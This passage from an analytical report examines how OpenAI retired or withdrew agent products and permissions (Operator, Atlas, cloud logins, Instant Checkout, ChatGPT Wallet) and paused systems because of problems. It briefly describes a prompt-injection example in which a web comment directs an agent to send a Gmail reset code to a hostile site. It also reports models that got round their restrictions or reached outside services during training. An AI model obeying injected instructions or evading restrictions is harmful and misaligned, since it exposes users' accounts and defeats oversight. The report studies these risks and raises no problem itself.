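| OpenAI withdraws the signing key | Recognition of the agent by websites | All of the above |

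Taking only one of these steps may not be enough. For instance, if the shop has saved its own copy of the card, removing the card from Wallet may not stop the dot from buying there while the dot is still logged in.

The email is the hardest to undo, because the client will still know the price even if the user sends a correction or asks them to delete the quote.

The user can do more about the contract, as long as it hasn't left ChatGPT. Disconnecting the mail account doesn't delete the copy, so the user has to delete the chat. OpenAI says data from Google apps follows the rules for the chat that contains it. It schedules deleted chats for permanent removal within 30 days, unless it has already separated them from the user's identity or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. The user has to delete saved files and memories separately. If the dot had also sent the contract to someone,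 that person would still have a copy after the chat was deleted.

The coat is the easiest to put right, because shops and banks dealt with bad orders long before agents existed. The shop may accept a return and refund the $120. Under both ACP and Wallet, the merchant still handles returns and refunds. A revoked token shouldn't prevent a refund, since Stripe handles refunds as if the seller had received the payment method directly. But somebody still has to pay for the postage, and the shop may not be able to sell the coat as new.

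If the shop refuses, the user can try to dispute the charge with the bank. Removing the card doesn't reverse a past charge. OpenAI's *Removing a payment method* says the same about cards used to pay OpenAI itself. Wallet purchases keep the card's usual protection for eligible disputes, such as those over defective goods.

A user is less likely to win a dispute over a coat in the wrong size. According to Fortune (2026), Visa will ask essentially the same questions about an agent's purchase as about any other: whether the consumer intended to buy and whether the merchant processed the sale correctly. Here the shop sent what the dot ordered, and the user approved the purchase. Wallet keeps a record of each approval, which would help a user whose dot bought something other than what they approved, but it probably hurts this user.

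Visa describes a harder case, in which the buyer and the merchant both did everything right and "something happened in the middle". It is changing its token system and the data it collects to handle such cases. Until banks have decided more of these disputes, it's hard to know how often users will get their money back when the agent was at fault.

The order of the steps also affects who has to deal with open purchases. A dot that can still use the shop account could cancel the coat before it ships, but once the user ends the session, they have to cancel it themselves. If OpenAI cut off shopping for 200,000 people at once, they would all have to handle their own open orders. OpenAI could avoid some of that by barring new purchases first and letting agents cancel and return existing orders for a few more weeks.

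## Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas: retired products and surviving permissions

By autumn 2026 OpenAI had closed Operator, ChatGPT agent and Atlas, three products whose agents could use websites for people. Most of what those agents could do remained available in a successor, often to more users than before. The main exception was signing in to websites from OpenAI's cloud browser, which users could not do for several weeks in summer 2026.

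### How each product ended

Operator ended roughly as OpenAI had planned. When it launched the agent in January 2025, OpenAI said it would build Operator's abilities into ChatGPT once it was confident that they were safe and usable at scale. It announced the merger into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and closed the separate Operator site on 31 August, 45 days later. If OpenAI applied its own condition, it closed Operator because it thought the agent was ready for more people, so the closure was closer to an expansion than a rollback.

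Hall reports in *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* that on 9 July 2026 OpenAI's James Sun gave 9 August as the target date for ending Atlas, which left users about 30 days. The browser was less than ten months old. According to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*, OpenAI had been working publicly since March on a desktop "super" app to combine ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent, Codex. Atlas users could move to the new ChatGPT desktop app, which had its own browser, or add a ChatGPT extension to Chrome.

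The move still took some work. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Atlas Shuts Down Aug. 9* (2026) advised users to export their bookmarks and expect to sign in to websites again. It advised IT departments to run a representative task in the replacement and record any login failures or changed permissions before removing Atlas.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a date for the end of ChatGPT agent. Its help page opens with a notice that the product is no longer available and that people should use ChatGPT Work, but still has the old instructions for starting it below. The ChatGPT release notes for 9 July 2026 have separate entries for the launch of Work, the retirement of Atlas and even the retirement of group chats. Agent mode, as ChatGPT agent was called in the menu, had no separate entry for its retirement that day or at any time up to 30 October. OpenAI probably phased it out as Work reached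 more accounts.

### Old and new permissions side by side

The table compares the three retired products with ChatGPT Work, which runs in the cloud and in the desktop app. Most of the terms come from OpenAI's launch announcements and help pages, including the browser's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*. The entry on ChatGPT agent's terminal, which runs commands and code, comes from TestingCatalog's *OpenAI unveils Agent Mode in ChatGPT for complex task handling* (2025).

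| Permission | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Atlas agent mode | ChatGPT Work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Pro users in the US at launch | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | Plus, Pro and Business, on macOS | The same paid plans on web and mobile; every plan on desktop | Grew |
| Logged-in browsing | Yes, once the user signed in | Yes, once the user signed in; logins persisted | Yes, in the user's own browser | Desktop: yes. Cloud: no at launch, then Plus and Pro from 25 August 2026 | Shrank in the cloud, then returned for Plus and Pro |
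| Connected apps | None announced | Mainly as sources for research | None announced | Reads from apps and acts in them, including on a schedule | Grew |
| Code execution | None announced | Yes, in a terminal | Not in the browser | Yes, with Codex technology | Stayed for ChatGPT agent's users, grew for the others |
| Consequential steps | Approval before orders and emails | Approval for high-impact actions | Agent trained to ask before many important actions | Approval before bookings, payments and similar steps; auto-review | Stayed |

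Some of the growth came from removing old limits. For example, the agent could not download files in Atlas, but in the desktop app's browser it can start downloads and *may* ask before saving one.

Enterprise customers also got a looser default. OpenAI had left agent mode off until a workspace owner turned it on. Work was off during a two-week preview, then came on automatically on 23 July 2026 unless an administrator opted out, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. A company that had never enabled ChatGPT agent could therefore get a more capable agent without anyone there approving it.

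### How users lost cloud logins

Users noticed that agent mode had disappeared before OpenAI explained why. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, Bradleycooper reported that the option had vanished from every chat. Pasting in an old agent-mode tag brought it back until the page refreshed, so the user suspected that OpenAI was disabling the feature on its servers.

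A support representative replied that OpenAI was investigating and suggested typing "@agent" instead. One user then found that the option still appeared in the compact menu shown in narrow browser windows. Others said that neither workaround worked, and one wrote that "@agent" had worked only a day earlier. The cause may have been a bug, a gradual shutdown of agent mode, or both. The support staff don't seem to have known at first that the product was ending.

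The thread shows what some users experienced but not how many others had the same experience. One user counted eight reports, a tiny number for a product with millions of subscribers, but most people who lose a feature never post about it.

The complaints about Work are easier to check. One user in *Agent mode menu disappeared* wrote that Work could open LinkedIn but not continue once the site asked for a login. Another used to give the old agent a test account's username and password so it could try out some software. Work would not try out the software, even after the user had logged in by hand.

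The July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT's cloud browser worked only on public pages at launch. It did not accept passwords, sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task stopped if a site required any of these. The browser could save cookies but could not use them to get into an account.

OpenAI did withdraw a permission when it replaced ChatGPT agent. The agent had run in a browser on OpenAI's computers and stayed logged in between tasks, but its replacement could not log in from a browser on those computers.

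The loss affected only the cloud, though. In the desktop app, users could sign in to a website and let ChatGPT carry on, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives the example of filling out a form on a site where the user is already signed in. ChatGPT could also reach services such as Gmail through connected apps. The loss probably most affected people who used sites without a plugin and either worked from a phone or wanted tasks to continue with their computer off.

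### How cloud logins came back

On 25 August 2026, 47 days after it launched Work, OpenAI announced that the cloud browser could sign in to some websites. Its examples included signing up for a utility plan, booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office and checking the cost of an X-ray in an insurance portal. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* notes that OpenAI's documentation had ruled out such sign-ins shortly before the announcement.

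OpenAI changed how the login works. Under the old arrangement, the user took over the agent's browser and typed the password there. In the revised version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, OpenAI describes these steps:

1. ChatGPT reaches a login page and pauses.
2. A second AI model checks the request, and where the password would go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user can inspect the address and the live page, then types the password into a separate form.
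4. The form sends the password straight to the cloud browser, so the model controlling the browser never sees it.
5. ChatGPT resumes the task, and the login lasts until it expires or the user clears it.

The permission came back, but the feature did not always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer could not get it to work at all in Safari on a Mac. On an iPhone, it handled one site with a simple login and got into Apple's affiliate dashboard after the reviewer solved several CAPTCHAs by hand. Some other sites blocked the login. OpenAI cannot fix all of this alone, because each website decides whether to admit the cloud browser.

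It's also unclear whether everyone got the permission back. The August announcement covered Plus and Pro, but Business, Enterprise and Edu users had been able to log in with ChatGPT agent too. On the same day, OpenAI told Enterprise and Edu customers about new scheduled tasks and did not mention sign-in. The revised help page describes sign-in without limiting it to particular plans, so organisations may have regained it later. (Some Business customers also got dots in late September, which can sign in to websites.)

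### The five questions applied

| Question | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the set shrink? | No clear loss | Yes: cloud logins and payments | No clear loss |
| For whom? | Does not apply | Paying users who relied on the cloud browser | Does not apply |
| For how long? | Does not apply | Probably seven weeks at most for logins on Plus and Pro; unclear for organisations | Does not apply |
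| Because of a problem? | None given | None given | None given |
| What remained? | Nearly everything, in ChatGPT agent | Connected apps, code, desktop logins | Nearly everything, in the desktop app and Chrome |
| Result | Replacement | Replacement with a temporary withdrawal | Replacement |

The withdrawal may have been temporary, since OpenAI repeatedly described the limits as applying "at launch" and probably meant to add sign-in later. But it did not say what condition it had to meet first, and users could not know how long they would wait.

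These endings are good evidence that OpenAI can close a product within weeks. They are much weaker evidence that it can end a permission, because almost every user could switch to another product. If OpenAI had closed Atlas and also barred its agents from every logged-in website, users and any businesses that had come to rely on the agents would have had far more reason to object.

The loss of cloud logins is better evidence that OpenAI can take a permission away from paying customers. It apparently did so without telling them. Some complained, and one threatened to switch to a competitor. The episode can't show whether OpenAI would withdraw a permission to stop a hazard, or keep it withdrawn if the complaints went on for a year.

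### What websites had to change

Merchants had little reason to resist, because OpenAI spared them most of the work. Many websites use a security service, such as Cloudflare or Akamai, to decide which automated visitors to admit. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* tells site owners to look for Work's browser under the retired products' names. Akamai calls it ChatGPT Agent, Cloudflare customers have to search for "ChatGPT Operator", and Vercel, a web-hosting company, still identifies it as chatgpt-operator.

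A shop that had admitted ChatGPT agent through one of these entries could therefore admit Work without changing its settings. Closing the old product caused that shop almost no disruption, but the shop also never had to agree to the successor. An owner who changed nothing would have admitted an agent that could log in, then one that couldn't, then one that could again.

### Was safety the reason?

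OpenAI gave no safety reason for any of the three endings. It presented Operator's merger as a way to get updated capabilities. When it announced Work, OpenAI said the new browser features built on what it had learned from Atlas. Its guidance for Atlas users mentions security only as a reason to leave promptly, because a discontinued browser may stop receiving security updates. The help page gives no reason for ending ChatGPT agent.

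OpenAI may have had reasons it didn't publish, most likely for launching Work without cloud login. It may have thought it too risky to let Work use people's accounts while nobody was watching. That would fit with the phishing check that arrived when login was restored, and with OpenAI allowing logins from the start on the desktop, where the user can see the page. But ChatGPT agent had been logging in from the cloud for a year, and OpenAI may not have finished the feature for Work in time for the launch. Without a statement from the company, the second explanation is at least as plausible.

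### Safeguards in a merger

Someone who thinks OpenAI can correct its mistakes might reply that withdrawing permissions is the wrong test, because OpenAI can also correct mistakes when it merges products, by keeping the old safeguards and adding better ones.

Work kept the approval step before consequential actions and, once logins returned, the option for the user to take over the browser. By default, the cloud browser now also needs the user's approval before it visits a new website, which OpenAI does not mention in its instructions for ChatGPT agent. This extra step is a small withdrawal of permission, and OpenAI made it while expanding the product.

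Oversight inside companies improved as well. The compliance logs for ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, such as what it did on its virtual computer. OpenAI says the logs for Work also cover actions, which would help an administrator find out what an agent did in a customer's account.

Other safeguards ended, such as Atlas's ban on downloads and the Enterprise default that kept agent mode off. It is hard to judge whether the merger made the agents safer overall, because they can also act in more apps and work alone for longer.

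Retiring the products did not remove the original hazard, because Work, like ChatGPT agent, can read Gmail and open web pages. OpenAI illustrated an attack on ChatGPT agent with the example of a user who asks it to find a restaurant for a group dinner. On a web page, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to a hostile site.

### The model that developers used

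When OpenAI launched Operator, it said it would soon offer the underlying model through its API so that developers could build their own computer-using agents. The version it released to them was called computer-use-preview.

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut this model down on 23 July, according to its *Deprecations*. The same notice covered a batch of older models, and OpenAI said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier to choose a model. Developers had 92 days' notice, three times as long as Atlas users. In an email that a forum user copied into *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI promised a newer alternative for each model on the list.

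In *Is computer-use-preview retiring with no replacement?*, a developer asked OpenAI about its plans for a production version and noted that Microsoft, which also distributes OpenAI's models, could not keep offering this one after OpenAI retired it. A business that had dealt only with Microsoft could therefore lose the model because of OpenAI's decision.

OpenAI had reserved the right to retire preview models much faster, with as little as two weeks' notice. It advises against using them for critical business work unless the customer can switch quickly. If safety or compliance requires an earlier end, OpenAI promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible. These terms are more explicit than anything it said about ending the three consumer products. A developer who read the terms had fair warning, which should make a sudden withdrawal easier to defend.

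The permission continued here too. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API, a service for building agents. These agents work in a browser that OpenAI hosts, while the developer's application handles sign-in and asks the user to approve websites. Hosting the browser should make the agents easier to stop, since OpenAI can presumably shut it down without waiting for the developer.

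### An ending without a ready replacement

In summer 2026, OpenAI withdrew individual users' sync connections, which copy an app's content into ChatGPT, before every replacement was ready. It told Enterprise and Edu customers on 10 August that it would switch the connections off in four days.

The notice listed twelve services. Google Drive, SharePoint and GitHub had plugins that customers could enable straight away, but the other nine had no replacement ready. For six of those, including the customer-support service Help Scout and the sales tool Pipedrive, OpenAI asked administrators to find the affected users and warn them that synced access would end. It said it was working with the providers on a replacement. By 16 October it had also retired administrator-managed sync connections.

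This comes much closer to ending a permission than the closure of Atlas does. However, the permission was for reading data, not for buying things or sending messages, and OpenAI did not attribute the change to a safety problem. OpenAI also said it would start deleting the synced data on the day the connections ended, which it could do because the copies were on its own systems.

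## Instant Checkout: withdrawn from merchants, then followed by ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, the buy button inside ChatGPT, on 29 September 2025. Less than six months later, it announced that merchants would use their own checkouts instead. This is the clearest case of OpenAI ending a payment permission after other companies had built on it.

Instant Checkout ended smoothly. The merchants who spoke to the press did not object, and some had already decided they preferred to handle sales themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI gave its agents a new way to pay, ChatGPT Wallet. This is some evidence that OpenAI could take back a dangerous permission, but merchants may have accepted losing this one only because it had never earned them much.

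### What merchants had to build

To sell through Instant Checkout, a merchant had to support ACP. OpenAI's *Key concepts* divides the work into a product feed, a checkout and payments.

The feed is a file that lists each product with its price, stock and delivery options. The merchant sent OpenAI a sample to check, then a fresh copy every day, so ChatGPT could show current products when someone asked for, say, running shoes.

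The checkout was probably the hardest part. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, merchants had to set up five endpoints, which are addresses on their own servers that ChatGPT could contact to start, change, complete, cancel or look up an order. A purchase went like this:

1. The user tapped "Buy", and ChatGPT asked the shop's server to open a checkout session.
2. The server replied with the price, tax and shipping options.
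3. If the user changed the address or the shipping, the server worked out a new total.
4. The user confirmed, and ChatGPT sent the shop a payment token, which the shop charged through its usual payment company.
5. The shop's server notified ChatGPT that the order existed, and again whenever its status changed.

In OpenAI's sample order, a $3.00 item with $0.30 tax and $1.00 standard shipping totals $4.30. If the user switches to $5.00 express shipping, the shop has to send back a new total of $8.30. ChatGPT only displayed these figures, so a mistake in the shop's code would have reached the buyer uncorrected.

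OpenAI told merchants who already used Stripe that they could accept payments from agents by adding as little as one line of code. This change covered only payments. Merchants also had to pass a series of tests before going live, according to OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production*. For example, they had to simulate a sold-out item and a declined card, and show that sending the same request twice was safe.

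OpenAI gave merchants an incentive to offer Instant Checkout. It said that when several merchants sold the same product, whether they offered Instant Checkout was one factor in how ChatGPT ranked them, although products with Instant Checkout got no preference in its results.

Most individual sellers probably did very little of this themselves. Shopify, which provides the software behind millions of online shops, supplied product data from its own catalogue and ran the orders through its existing systems. Etsy presumably connected its marketplace once for all its sellers. So even if many sellers had products in Instant Checkout, only a few companies may have written code for it.

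### How well it sold

OpenAI said at launch that more than a million Shopify merchants were "coming soon". Only about a dozen went live, according to press reports. Etsy made millions of items available, and Walmart reportedly offered about 200,000 products from November 2025.

Other companies made plans around the service. In October 2025 PayPal agreed to put its digital wallet into ChatGPT, and its shares rose 9.3% in early trading, according to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025). Capital Brief's *OpenAI, PayPal partner to launch first payments wallet on ChatGPT* reported that the agreement was due to begin in 2026 and that PayPal would support Instant Checkout as part of it.

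An Etsy spokesperson said the company had not seen a large volume of Instant Checkout sales, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout*. Etsy wasn't especially surprised, because ChatGPT was still a new place to shop. But it valued the visitors that ChatGPT's recommendations sent to its own site.

Daniel Danker, who runs Walmart's AI and product work, told Wired that the share of interested shoppers who went on to buy was a third as high for products sold inside ChatGPT as for products that required a click through to Walmart's site. For example, if 30,000 people looked at a product in ChatGPT and 3% of them would buy it on Walmart's site, Walmart would get 900 orders if they clicked through but only 300 if they used Instant Checkout.

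The two groups contained different products, so the comparison isn't perfect. If Walmart had put its less popular items into Instant Checkout, they would have sold worse anywhere. But Danker also gave an explanation unrelated to the choice of products. Instant Checkout handled one item at a time, and customers feared they would get five boxes when they wanted one. Many already had other things in their Walmart cart and did not want to pay for one item separately.

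If Danker is right, Walmart probably gained sales when Instant Checkout ended. That would make the withdrawal unusual, because the companies that had worked to support Instant Checkout may have been better off without it.

### Why OpenAI ended it

OpenAI's official reason, given in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026), was that the first version of Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. The company said it would let merchants use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products.

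Press reports give several other reasons:

- **Few purchases.** OpenAI staff had noticed that people were using ChatGPT to research products but not to buy them, according to a report by The Information that Modern Retail relayed.
- **Slow growth.** OpenAI reportedly had to add merchants one by one.
- **Sales tax.** OpenAI reportedly had no system for handling it.
- **The fee.** Quartz (2026) reported that few merchants joined, partly because OpenAI took 4% of each sale. OpenAI itself had only called the fee small.

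The report about sales tax is puzzling because OpenAI's documentation makes the merchant responsible for calculating and charging it. One possible explanation is that many US states require online marketplaces to collect sales tax for their sellers. If OpenAI risked being treated as a marketplace, it would have needed its own system for collecting the tax, regardless of its documentation.

The other reasons are consistent with each other. In October 2025 an executive at a large retailer told Modern Retail that Instant Checkout still needed live stock levels, coupons, promotions, customer data, a link to the store's loyalty programme and in-store pick-up. OpenAI never added all of these. Shoppers with coupons or loyalty points therefore had a good reason to buy on the retailer's site, and retailers with few sales in ChatGPT had little incentive to do more work on Instant Checkout.

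None of these reasons is about safety. Poor sales are enough to explain the end of Instant Checkout, and neither OpenAI nor the press attributed it to agents spending too much or buying the wrong thing. Quartz did report in June 2026 that banks and merchants had raised those worries.

### How the ending reached merchants

Outsiders had little warning. In mid-February 2026, five weeks before the announcement, Digital Commerce 360 (2026) still described in-chat checkout as part of a broader OpenAI strategy to build commerce into AI.

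The Information reported in early March that OpenAI was scaling back Instant Checkout. On 11 March Shopify emailed its merchants about a new arrangement that would let buyers "complete purchases inside ChatGPT". Modern Retail's *Shopify says purchases are coming ‘inside ChatGPT’ through agentic storefronts* (2026) explained that this was misleading, because ChatGPT would show the products but buyers would usually pay in the merchant's own online shop. OpenAI then confirmed that Instant Checkout was "moving to Apps", and published its reason on 24 March.

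OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a shutdown date or notice period for Instant Checkout, whereas it later gave developers 92 days' notice before shutting down its computer-use model. But according to Modern Retail, retailers that had decided to handle sales themselves made that decision together with OpenAI. A merchant in those talks would have known much more than one still writing its endpoints.

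### What became useless and what stayed in use

| What the merchant built | After March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Product feed | Still in use, because ChatGPT continued to show products from it |
| Checkout endpoints | No longer needed for ChatGPT orders by merchants that moved to their own checkout |
| Order updates | Needed only until existing orders were complete |
| Payment tokens | No longer needed for ChatGPT orders by those merchants, but possibly useful with other companies' agents |

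Merchants that had built only a feed lost nothing, and the feed became more important. In the same announcement, OpenAI extended ACP to help people find products and said that Target, Sephora, Nordstrom, Lowe's, Best Buy, The Home Depot and Wayfair had already connected to it for this purpose.

A merchant that had also built the checkout lost most of the value of that work, at least for ChatGPT. It may have been able to use the code elsewhere, since ACP is an open standard. commercetools, a software company that helped launch ACP, says the standard also works with Microsoft's Copilot. But the company has an interest in ACP's success, so its claim is not strong evidence that shops sold much this way. Stripe's *Sell through agents with Agentic Commerce Suite* describes a similar service for businesses that want their products available through several agents. By default, Stripe manages the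 checkout for them.

OpenAI also reused part of the design. By November 2026 it was testing plugins that open a shop's own checkout inside ChatGPT, as its *Product checkout conversion spec* describes. ChatGPT gives the plugin at least a product number and a quantity, in a format that matches the old checkout session. A merchant with working endpoints would have a head start but would still have to build the plugin.

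A company can't always switch off an integration on the day a permission ends, because earlier orders may still need updates. Someone who bought a coat on the last day might return it three weeks later. Under ACP, the shop was supposed to notify ChatGPT of the refund so that the order's status stayed correct. The shop presumably had to keep the code that sent these updates running for a while after it stopped taking new orders.

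Nobody seems to have published what this cost merchants. It probably cost a small shop on Shopify almost nothing. A large retailer with its own systems may have needed weeks of engineers' time, but the expense would have been very small for a company of that size.

### Did it end for everyone?

OpenAI's documentation conflicts with its announcement. In November 2026, more than seven months after OpenAI moved away from Instant Checkout, its *Agentic Checkout Spec* still described the service as "currently available to approved partners" and included a link to apply.

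OpenAI may have forgotten to update the page. The treatment of MCP, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software, suggests this, because the page still describes the checkout's support for it as coming "in the future", although OpenAI's new checkout plugins already use it. Or OpenAI may have kept the old system running for a few partners. The words "approved partners" don't show which is true, because merchants had to apply from the first day, and OpenAI uses the same phrase about product feeds, which it still accepts.

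In practice, OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout from most merchants, though some partners may have kept it. An Etsy spokesperson said it was going away, and Quartz reported that OpenAI had discontinued it in March.

OpenAI also withdrew only one way of buying. ChatGPT agent, which worked through shops' ordinary websites, was still available in March 2026 and could pay until OpenAI replaced it that summer. So the case resembles that of the invented company that removed its buy button because few people used it.

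### What merchants did next

Large retailers mostly built apps inside ChatGPT, which gave them more control over what the shopper saw.

Walmart's app launched on the day of OpenAI's announcement. It takes shoppers from ChatGPT's suggestions into a Walmart environment, where they can link their Walmart account, use its loyalty scheme and pay Walmart. The retailer's own chatbot, Sparky, was also to work inside ChatGPT, and Walmart planned a similar arrangement with Google's Gemini a month later. The app at least made Walmart responsible for solving the problem of the five boxes.

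Etsy said the end of Instant Checkout would not change its strategy much. It began building its own app because that would give it more control than Instant Checkout's fixed template. Sephora announced an app with beauty advice and loyalty rewards. Lowe's used its app to show product details and stock, then sent shoppers to its website to pay.

Shopify instead switched on its "agentic storefronts" for merchants by default and let them change the settings afterwards. Merchants do not have to build an app. ChatGPT shows the product, and the buyer pays in the merchant's shop, either in a browser inside the ChatGPT mobile app or in a separate tab on a computer. Merchants had to apply for Instant Checkout, so its replacement could reach far more of them, many of whom may never have made a decision about it.

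Some accounts say people can pay for groceries inside Instacart's ChatGPT app, but Modern Retail, which spoke to the company in March 2026, reported that the app links to Instacart's website for checkout. Instacart said this let it show live stock and prices and handle substitutions. Modern Retail's account is the better evidence for that date, but the others could be right about an earlier version if Instacart moved payment to its site when Instant Checkout ended.

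Instacart told Modern Retail that only a very small percentage of its orders began with an AI agent, so it had little to lose either way.

### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026, nearly eight months after it announced the end of Instant Checkout. It had prepared for the launch in June, when it agreed with Visa that its agents would be able to pay, in principle, at any of the more than 175 million places that accept Visa cards. The Next Web called this OpenAI's "second run at commerce".

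Wallet removes the need to add merchants one by one. A dot shops on the merchant's ordinary website, so merchants that already take cards online don't have to build a checkout for ChatGPT.

A shop may still have to change its security settings. Help Net Security expects merchants to do most of the adjusting, since many have spent years setting up their systems to block automated purchases. Fraud checks may also reject a purchase that the cardholder approved. OpenAI published a guide for merchants and is working with fraud-prevention companies, including Forter and Riskified, to reduce such mistakes.

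| | Instant Checkout | ChatGPT Wallet at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Shops | Those that applied and built for it | Any compatible website that doesn't block agents |
| Buyers | Free, Plus and Pro users in the US | A limited number of adult Pro users in the US with an eligible US card |
| How the agent buys | ChatGPT contacts the shop's server | A dot uses the shop's website |
| Approval | User taps "Buy" and confirms the order, shipping and payment | User reviews the purchase and passes a security check, such as a fingerprint |
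| OpenAI's share of the sale | A small fee (4%, according to Quartz) | None at first |

Wallet therefore reaches many more shops but far fewer buyers than Instant Checkout did. OpenAI had offered Instant Checkout to Free users too, but Wallet works only through dots, which Free users don't have. The group is deliberately small, as Luke Gebb of American Express told CNBC that it made sense to "start it in a contained environment" and expand from there, according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*.

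Instant Checkout required the user's approval for every purchase, and Wallet does too. Wallet's check is stricter, but more can go wrong before it. Instant Checkout users tapped a product they were shown, whereas a dot may choose the shop, the product and the size before it asks for approval.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports OpenAI's warning that an approved payment does not necessarily mean the shop has accepted the order. Users have to look for the shop's own confirmation.

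The advance approval that OpenAI plans for Wallet was not part of the first release, according to Hindustan Times. Instant Checkout never offered it.

### Shops that refuse agents

Wallet changes the way shops give their consent. A merchant had to apply to join Instant Checkout, so a shop that did nothing stayed out. A dot with Wallet can try to buy from any shop, so a shop that does nothing may be letting agents in. (It may also be keeping them out by accident, if its security system blocks them.)

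Some large companies have refused to let AI agents buy from them. United Airlines said two days before the launch that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Delta also bans agent purchases. According to Perez, in *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you*, Amazon is the largest retailer to refuse, and it does so because it wants its customers to use its own agent, Alexa.

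These refusals are a kind of withdrawal, made by the shop rather than OpenAI. But each refusal protects only the shop that makes it, and a small shop may not have anyone who knows how to change the settings.

### Why merchants let Instant Checkout go

The simplest explanation is that few businesses depended on Instant Checkout. About a dozen Shopify merchants had gone live, Etsy had seen few sales, and Walmart's customers were more likely to buy if they left ChatGPT, so merchants had little reason to fight to keep it. If this is the whole explanation, the case is weak evidence that OpenAI could withdraw a payment permission that merchants were making money from.

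A more hopeful explanation is that merchants may want so much control over their customers that they will usually be glad when an AI company gives up part of the sale. DoorDash said the end of Instant Checkout matched its own aim of bringing its existing service to customers. The travel company Expedia said travellers wanted to book with a brand they trusted. Marshal Cohen, who advises retailers at the research firm Circana, asked why a retailer would give someone else control of its customers when it could be showing them other products. If this explanation is right, OpenAI could have withdrawn Instant Checkout without much trouble even if it had been popular.

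Merchants clearly wanted control. They were asking for coupons and loyalty schemes in October 2025, months before the service failed, so they didn't invent this preference afterwards. Etsy and Walmart acted on it by choosing apps.

But they might not have given up a successful checkout so easily. The executive who listed the missing features was describing what would make Instant Checkout "ready for prime time", which suggests that the retailer might have used a better version. Merchants also often accept less control in return for more customers. Etsy sellers, for example, use Etsy's checkout instead of their own because the buyers are on Etsy. If Instant Checkout had brought Walmart three times as many orders instead of a third as many, Walmart's executives would probably have talked about it very differently.

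The companies that spoke to Modern Retail were also mostly large ones with well-known brands and good websites. A small shop with a clumsy checkout page might have been happy to let ChatGPT handle checkout. PayPal had different interests. It makes money when people pay with PayPal, so it would not obviously benefit from retailers running their own checkout.

OpenAI also made the withdrawal easier for merchants by still showing their products in ChatGPT and now letting them sell to shoppers on their own terms. It might not be able to offer that in an emergency. If criminals had found a way to make ChatGPT send shoppers to fake shops, for example, OpenAI might have had to stop showing products, close the apps and end Instant Checkout all at once. Merchants would then have lost the visitors as well as the checkout.

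Low dependence therefore seems to explain most of what happened, while the wish for control explains why merchants moved to apps and their own checkouts. Even if control mattered more than this, the lesson may not apply to Wallet, where merchants already keep their own checkout, prices and customer relationships. If OpenAI withdrew Wallet, a merchant that wanted control would gain nothing new and would lose whatever sales the dots had been bringing in.

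Those sales are probably tiny now. Wallet is new and open to few people, and Perez notes that DoorDash and Uber have so far reported few orders from AI agents. Meta's Muse may be an exception, since shopping has become one of the most popular uses of its app. OpenAI could most likely withdraw Wallet today as easily as it withdrew Instant Checkout. Withdrawing it would be harder once a shop had hired staff and ordered stock expecting dots to keep buying.

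## Permissions and systems paused because of a problem

OpenAI ended Instant Checkout because it sold too little. The case for releasing agents in stages depends instead on companies switching off a permission or system when they find a hazard. OpenAI has done this several times, but nearly always with models that only its own staff were using. Anthropic, a competitor, did so in the largest public case, under orders from the US government.

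| Case | Trigger | What stopped | On public release? | Who depended on it | Duration | What had changed on return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browse with Bing (OpenAI, 2023) | ChatGPT could show paywalled text | Reading live web pages | Yes, as a test feature | Plus subscribers | July to late September 2023 | Websites could opt out |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, 2026) | US export controls, after a report of a way past its safeguards | All use of the model | Yes, for three days | Customers and developers worldwide | 12 June to 1 July | A stricter filter, with more false alarms |
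| Long-horizon model (OpenAI, 2026) | The model got round its restrictions | Staff access | No | OpenAI staff | Not published; over by early July | Monitoring of whole sessions, new tests, further training |
| Research pause (OpenAI, summer 2026) | The Hugging Face incident; signs that the coming Astra model might be dangerous in cyberattacks | Some training, and research jobs that ran code or could reach the internet | No | OpenAI staff | Two weeks for training of models meant for release; longer for many jobs | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
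| September pause (OpenAI, 2026) | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training, evaluation and internal tool use for the most capable models | No | OpenAI staff | Until 1 October, 11 days by OpenAI's count | No live internet during frontier training |

### Browse with Bing

Browse with Bing let paying ChatGPT users ask about live web pages. OpenAI switched it off in July 2023, about two months after introducing it, because users who asked for the full text of a page could sometimes get a paywalled article. OpenAI restored it in late September, and website owners could then block it with robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors should not open.

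OpenAI took the Browse with Bing permission away from paying customers for nearly three months because of a problem. But few businesses, if any, had built on it, and publishers had reason to want it gone. By contrast, if OpenAI stopped its agents from acting in connected apps, most of the outside companies involved would want the permission back.

### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5

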